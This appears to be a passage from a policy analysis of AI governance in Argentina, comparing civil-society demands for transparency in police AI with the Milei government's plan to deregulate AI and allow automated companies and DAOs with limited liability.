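Vía Libre's most detailed demands are in CELS's *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública* (2024), the information request that seven organisations sent to Bullrich on 21 August 2024. It has seventeen numbered sections, and the organisations gave the ministry fifteen working days to answer. The table compares it with what Amnesty recommended two years later.

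| Item | Request signed by Vía Libre, 2024 | Amnesty International, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Not requested | Compulsory for public and private users |
| Purchase documents | Minutes, technical reports, and names of the officials who set the specifications | Regular publication of contracts and suppliers |
| Data sources | Origin of images and crime records, and data used for training | Information needed to assess effects on rights |
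| Error rates | No figures requested, but asks for studies of bias | Not listed separately |
| Audits | Who audits the unit, and how | Independent oversight, with published results |
| Right to challenge | Asks about human review and a complaints procedure | Right to learn of surveillance and contest it before an independent body |

The request's most serious gap is that it omits error rates. As with the child benefit software, even a low error rate can harm many people. A camera network that scans a million faces a day and wrongly matches one in a thousand would send the police after 1,000 innocent people daily. An audit could reveal this only if the auditor counted false matches and published the number.

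A register would solve a different problem by disclosing systems that agencies don't announce. The seven organisations knew what to ask because the ministry had announced the unit in the official gazette. If an agency quietly buys scoring software, nobody outside it knows there is anything to request.

In the request, Vía Libre also asks whether the ministry considered the EU AI Act's ban on using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. Vía Libre is therefore willing to use European law's prohibitions as a standard, but it objects to the exceptions.

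According to CELS, Derechos Digitales and Fundación Vía Libre, the ministry replied briefly that it was working on tools and further rules, and promised strict respect for the constitution. ODIA, an Argentine group that monitors information law, received a similar reply to a second request in May 2025.

Advice from the AAIP addresses some of the same issues. The seven organisations asked whether the ministry had followed the agency's existing guide to data protection impact assessments. In September 2024 the AAIP issued another guide, on responsible AI, which encourages public bodies and companies to consider transparency and data protection from the design of a system through to its use. But the guides are recommendations and create no new obligations.

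The 2026 bill on algorithmic transparency and data protection would have more force because it would bind the national state. It covers much of what is in the request, including purchasing and human supervision. Vía Libre does not appear to have commented on the bill.

The Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Proyecto de resolución* (2026) would also request a report from the executive on the state's plans for AI, predictive modelling, large-scale data sharing and "digital twins", which are computer replicas used to simulate the effects of a policy. Such a report could be useful, but unlike a register, it would not have to be kept up to date.

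### Can the police disclose this safely?

The main counterargument is that disclosure helps criminals. If traffickers learn which phrases trigger an alert or which accounts the police follow, they will change their behaviour. Argentina's access to information law has an exception for national security, and its intelligence law protects the secrecy of intelligence work. Some of the organisations' 2024 questions come close to operational detail, such as which kinds of post count as warning signs and which indicators reveal a cyberattack in preparation. The ministry could reasonably have withheld part of those answers.

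Disclosing a supplier's name, a price, an error rate or an audit seems much less likely to help a trafficker. The government already publishes some of this. Amnesty found the Clearview and Maltego contracts on the state's own purchasing website, and the Federal Police put its drone video online. The ministry could have answered the general questions and given reasons for refusing each sensitive one.

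When a system involves sensitive material, a judge or an auditor can inspect it in confidence and publish only the conclusions. Amnesty wants Congress to set up its intelligence oversight commission properly and give it the power to examine surveillance technology. Amnesty also wants people to have a right, within legal limits, to learn that the state has watched them, perhaps once an investigation is over.

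The facial recognition system that Buenos Aires introduced in 2019 shows how secrecy can hide the way a state uses AI. The city was looking for about 40,000 wanted people but made roughly ten million biometric lookups, by Amnesty International's count. A technical examination found 15,459 people in the search engine who weren't on the wanted list. The searches included the then president and vice president, according to the Buenos Aires Herald. This became public because rights groups sued and a judge investigated.

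The courts suspended the system in 2022 and required an impact assessment before the city could restart it. The supplier then refused to explain how its software worked, citing intellectual property, and by August 2025 the case had been stuck for two years. The obstacle was commercial secrecy, which is unrelated to protecting an investigation. A public agency could avoid this problem by requiring auditor access in the contract. In 2025, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that intellectual property did not justify withholding the code of a state Covid app, because the country's access-to-information law did not list it as a ground for refusal.

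### Who gets heard

The Chamber of Deputies began its expert meetings on the AI bills on 6 August 2024, about a week after the ministry announced its unit. Granero and Schapasnik were among the speakers, but it is unclear whether Gollan's committee invited Vía Libre. The meetings did not lead to a general law.

These meetings were a fairly weak form of participation, because a committee can choose whom to invite and doesn't have to explain why it rejects their advice. The meetings also covered the bills in Congress, not the security unit, which already existed and didn't require a vote.

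Vía Libre's clearest known request about who should be heard predates the current debate and concerns the city of Buenos Aires. In April 2022 it joined ADC (2022), an Argentine civil rights association, along with CELS, ODIA and Amnesty, in asking the city legislature to convene specialists and civil society organisations to analyse and propose rules for surveillance technology. Vía Libre and the others said the city was using this technology without the controls its own law required. No similar statement by Vía Libre about the 2024 meetings is known.

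That request leaves out the people most affected by surveillance unless an organisation speaks for them. Amnesty's proposals are broader and include a role for affected communities in making AI law. Amnesty also wants a working group of oversight bodies, civil society and experts, with deadlines and a defined mandate, to review the security unit.

Vía Libre involves non-specialists in a more practical way through EDIA, a free tool that lets people test language models without writing code. The name is a Spanish acronym for "stereotypes and discrimination in artificial intelligence". A user enters two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "women drive badly" and "men drive badly", and the tool shows which one the model rates as more likely. One pair is weak evidence, because a sentence may rate higher just for using a more common word. If the stereotyped version consistently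 rates higher across many pairs, the user has reasonable evidence of bias. EDIA also shows which words a model treats as close in meaning, so a user can check whether "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man".

A teacher in Córdoba may know local insults and assumptions that a foreign engineer has never heard. Vía Libre's HESEIA dataset draws on this kind of knowledge, using sentence pairs written by hundreds of secondary-school teachers and their students.

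EDIA can't do the same for most police AI. It tests how a model handles language, so it wouldn't reveal how often a camera system misidentifies dark-skinned people or whether a crime map sends patrols to the wrong neighbourhood. It also needs access to the model, which outsiders don't have when the state buys closed software.

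## How does Vía Libre's case stand against the government's case for leaving AI unregulated?

The government wants to attract AI companies by promising not to regulate them, while Vía Libre wants the law to start from people's rights. Neither the foundation nor Busaniche is known to have commented on the government's plan or its bill for automated companies, so a comparison must rely on what they have said about AI in general and about the police. The government has a good argument against writing detailed rules too early, but a weaker one against basic duties such as carrying insurance, keeping records and naming a person who answers for the company.

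### The government's argument

Milei's government began courting AI companies in 2024, and in May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google, Apple and Meta in California. Demian Reidel, then his chief economic adviser, argued that bad regulation had killed AI in Europe and that companies worried about similar rules in the United States would want a second base in a friendlier country. Besides light regulation, Argentina could offer engineers, energy and, in Patagonia, cold air for data centres.

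On 4 June 2026 the Financial Times published an opinion article that Milei wrote with help from Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister. In it, Milei promised that AI would stay unregulated, that Argentine law would recognise "non-human corporations", and that these would pay a low rate of company tax (Jaureguy, 2026, *Milei permitirá que "corporaciones no humanas" sean dirigidas por IA*).

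Milei's economic argument compares AI to the industrial revolution, when machines freed production from the limits of human muscle. He expects AI to free it from the limits of the human brain. Limited liability helped during the industrial revolution because shareholders could lose what they had put into a company but didn't have to pay its remaining debts. Milei argues that AI agents acting on their own judgement in unpredictable settings create real risks, so companies built around them need the same protection to exist. He also thinks it is too early to regulate AI and that the state understands too little about it.

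In New York in September, Milei promised limited liability for AI companies at the United Nations and to business audiences, according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). A few days later, iProfesional's *Milei promociona Argentina como un refugio sin reglas para la IA* (2026) relayed a New York Times report describing him as promoting the country as a refuge without AI rules. That description is slightly exaggerated, since consumer, data protection and criminal law would still apply.

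### What the company-law bill would allow

The government sent Congress its bill to replace the 1972 companies law on 29 May 2026. Much of the bill has little to do with AI. At a Senate hearing on 24 June, Paula Taddei Farfán, an official from the presidency's legal secretariat, said the reform would let partners design their own companies and would cut regulatory costs. In Muñoz's account, she wanted the state to stop presuming it knows better than private individuals how to organise a business.

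The bill adds two kinds of company, the automated company and the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). An automated company would need no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation, as Pessarini (2026) explained in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, a report for the news agency EFE. A DAO operates through a protocol, a set of rules written in software. Its members hold digital tokens instead of ordinary shares, and a shared ledger such as a blockchain records who owns them. EFE traced the bill to academic work by Emiliano Kargieman, chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic.

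Milei's article and the bill differ on how far a company can do without people. Under the article, a company could have human shareholders but wouldn't need them, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, although it would have to disclose who ultimately benefits from it. The bill's DAO chapter is more conventional. A promoter must sign the founding document, only identified members can buy or transfer tokens, and the administrators must be humans named in the public register. Whether an automated company would also need a human administrator is unconfirmed.

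If a DAO caused harm, even through a software fault, compensation would come from its own assets. An administrator would be personally liable for causing harm deliberately, abusing the position, or breaking the law, the company's statutes or its instructions. The promoter shares liability for what is done before registration and is normally released from it afterwards. A victim of a registered DAO could therefore usually collect only from the DAO's assets, unless an administrator was personally liable.

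The June hearing before the Senate's general legislation committee ended without a report. The committee's chair, Nadia Márquez, announced further technical meetings. Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the bill then stalled until August, when the governing party revived the committee debate. The bill was still in committee on 28 September, according to iProfesional's *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados y genera alerta* (2026). Its status in December is unconfirmed.

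### Who has objected

EFE consulted several experts for its September report and summed up their view as a warning that Argentina could become a "laboratory of artificial impunity". One of them, Oscar Soria, co-founder of The Common Initiative, a think tank on governance, the environment and digital integrity, called it irresponsible and dangerous to give legal personality to an autonomous AI entity. Legal personality means being able to own property, sign contracts and go to court in one's own name. It is unconfirmed whether EFE also spoke to Vía Libre, and Soria's words are not evidence of the foundation's view.

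His objection fits Milei's article better than it fits the DAO chapter. The bill would give legal personality to a company, as the law already does, and a DAO would have human administrators. But if an automated company needed neither human managers nor human shareholders, the distinction between the company and its software would mean little in practice, because the software could own property and make contracts through the company and nobody could overrule it.

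The historian Yuval Noah Harari also criticised Milei's plan in the Financial Times, and Milei replied, according to La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026). Their exchange drew attention to the bill abroad. The objections in the Senate were more practical and concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

### Can liability after the harm replace duties set beforehand?

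Liability has advantages over rules written in advance. A court can look at what happened, while a legislator has to guess which uses of AI will be dangerous. A small company avoids paperwork for a product that never hurts anyone, and the threat of damages gives its owners a reason to be careful. Ybarra (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* that Sturzenegger told senators there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe.

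But the threat only works if the company can pay. Suppose investors put $100,000 into an automated company that flies delivery drones. In a normal year it makes a profit of $200,000 and pays it all out to them. Each year there is also a 1% chance that a software fault will cause $50 million of damage. The average harm is $500,000 a year, 2.5 times the normal profit, so the business does more harm than good. The investors would still want to run it, because in a bad year they would lose only their $100,000. The victims would recover 0.2% of their losses.

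Ordinary companies can create the same problem, and courts sometimes make owners pay when they have used a company to defraud people. An automated company, however, may have no manager who fears losing a job, a reputation or, in a criminal case, their freedom. Sturzenegger may be right that a program makes fewer mistakes than a tired human manager, but he would need evidence for each kind of business.

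Proof is another difficulty. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), a legal news bulletin, considered how to attribute intent, liability and proof the most delicate legal point once a business has no human operators. Under the civil code's strict liability, a victim would not have to prove intent but would still need records to show that the software caused the harm. The DAO chapter would let the authorities demand information about how the technology works, but they would need a court order for code protected as intellectual property or an industrial secret. Commercial secrecy has already obstructed the review of facial recognition in Buenos Aires.

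Personal liability also depends partly on existing legal duties. A DAO administrator is liable for breaking the law, but if no law requires her to test the software or monitor it, she may not have broken the law by failing to do either. In this respect, the promise to leave AI unregulated weakens the liability that is supposed to make regulation unnecessary.

A rival bill from the Chamber of Deputies, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, suggests a compromise. It would also allow automated companies with limited liability and presume that their use of AI is lawful, but each company would have to name a person living in Argentina who answers for the system's lawful operation and for obligations to workers, consumers and the tax authority. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, administrators and partners who had tolerated the vacancy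 would be personally liable for obligations that arose during it. The company would also have to keep records that let a court reconstruct important automated decisions.

Above a certain size or level of risk, the company would need insurance. An insurer covering all the damage would charge at least $500,000 a year on average, so the drone investors would have to make the software safer or give up. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the software before anything went wrong, and the state wouldn't have to write a technical rule for every kind of machine.

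The rival bill has weaknesses too. An owner could appoint a person with no savings and no real control, the executive would set the insurance threshold later, and the register of critical algorithms would be voluntary. Its chapter on automated companies also doesn't require a human rights impact assessment. Insurance works well for damage that people notice and can price, such as a drone crash, but does much less for a rejected job applicant who never learns that a program was involved. Hidden harms like hers are the strongest case for a rights-based law.

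### Do light rules attract investment?

Argentina's own experience is a partial test, because the country has never had a general AI law. El Cronista cited a study by the Argentine Industrial Union and the consultancy Accenture, which estimated that AI could raise labour productivity by 1.2 percentage points a year. If that lasted ten years, output per worker would be about 13% higher than otherwise. Accenture sells advice on adopting AI, so the estimate may be generous, but even half that gain would matter to a country that has grown as little as Argentina. The same article reported that only one industrial company in three invests in AI. A general AI law can't be stopping the others, because Argentina doesn't have one. Cost, skills and access to credit seem more likely reasons.

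The government could reply that companies fear future rules, and that its promise removes this fear. However, Milei can't bind a future Congress, and the current one already has dozens of AI bills before it. Argentina holds a presidential election in 2027, so an investor planning to run a data centre for twenty years would be unwise to count on one president's policy.

The government seems to recognise this for the largest investments. RIGI, its incentive regime for big investments, has offered long-term guarantees on tax, customs and foreign exchange since 2024. In late May 2026 the government sent Congress an expanded version, the "Super RIGI", aimed mainly at large AI data centres. Jaureguy found that this bill offers lower taxes, better currency conditions and relief from export duties, but does not mention non-human corporations or set up a deregulated framework for AI companies. If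 the project succeeds, it will be hard to attribute its success to light AI rules.

The clearest sign of interest so far also came through RIGI. In October 2025, OpenAI and Sur Energy announced a letter of intent for a data centre in Argentina costing up to $25 billion. The letter doesn't oblige anyone to build. Data centres also depend less on local AI rules than the government implies, because European rules would still cover any model sold in Europe.

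Clear rules can attract investors. Granero told deputies in August 2024 that people want AI regulation partly because companies interested in investing in Argentina lack legal certainty. He opposes European-style penalties, so he had no obvious motive to overstate the point. A bank dealing with an automated company would want to know who can sign for it and who pays if it fails. The government's bill may answer some of these questions. If so, it would attract investment by adding law.

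The new company forms might draw some businesses that would not otherwise come. The experts EFE consulted called the plan unprecedented, although the US state of Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021. But the new forms could appeal most to owners who expect to cause harm they can't pay for. Milei says he doesn't want illicit capital, and disclosing the ultimate beneficiaries would help keep it out. Disclosure would not stop a legal but reckless business, whose owners may be happy to give their names.

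### Can the state exempt companies while using more AI itself?

Milei's case against regulation rests largely on distrust of the state. That distrust ought to make him want strict limits on police AI, because people can't opt out of the police as they usually can with a company. His government has moved in the opposite direction by creating a security AI unit and issuing a decree on police monitoring of social networks.

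The government could argue that it treats everyone alike, with no special AI law for companies or the state, and that the constitution already binds the police. That position would be consistent on AI legislation but less consistent on liberty, because people can use the constitution against the police only if they can find out what the police did.

Rules for the state's use of AI can be separated from rules for private companies. Vía Libre's most detailed demands concern the state, and the government's economic argument hardly applies to them. Publishing the Security Ministry's contracts and audits seems unlikely to keep investors out of Argentina. A libertarian could accept those demands and still oppose every new duty on private companies. Equally, evidence that the police misuse AI doesn't show that a firm selling accounting software needs the same controls.

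The separation fails where the state buys its AI from companies. If a supplier has no duty to keep records or test for errors, the ministry may not have any records or test results even if it wants to disclose them. An agency that prefers secrecy also has little reason to require them by contract.
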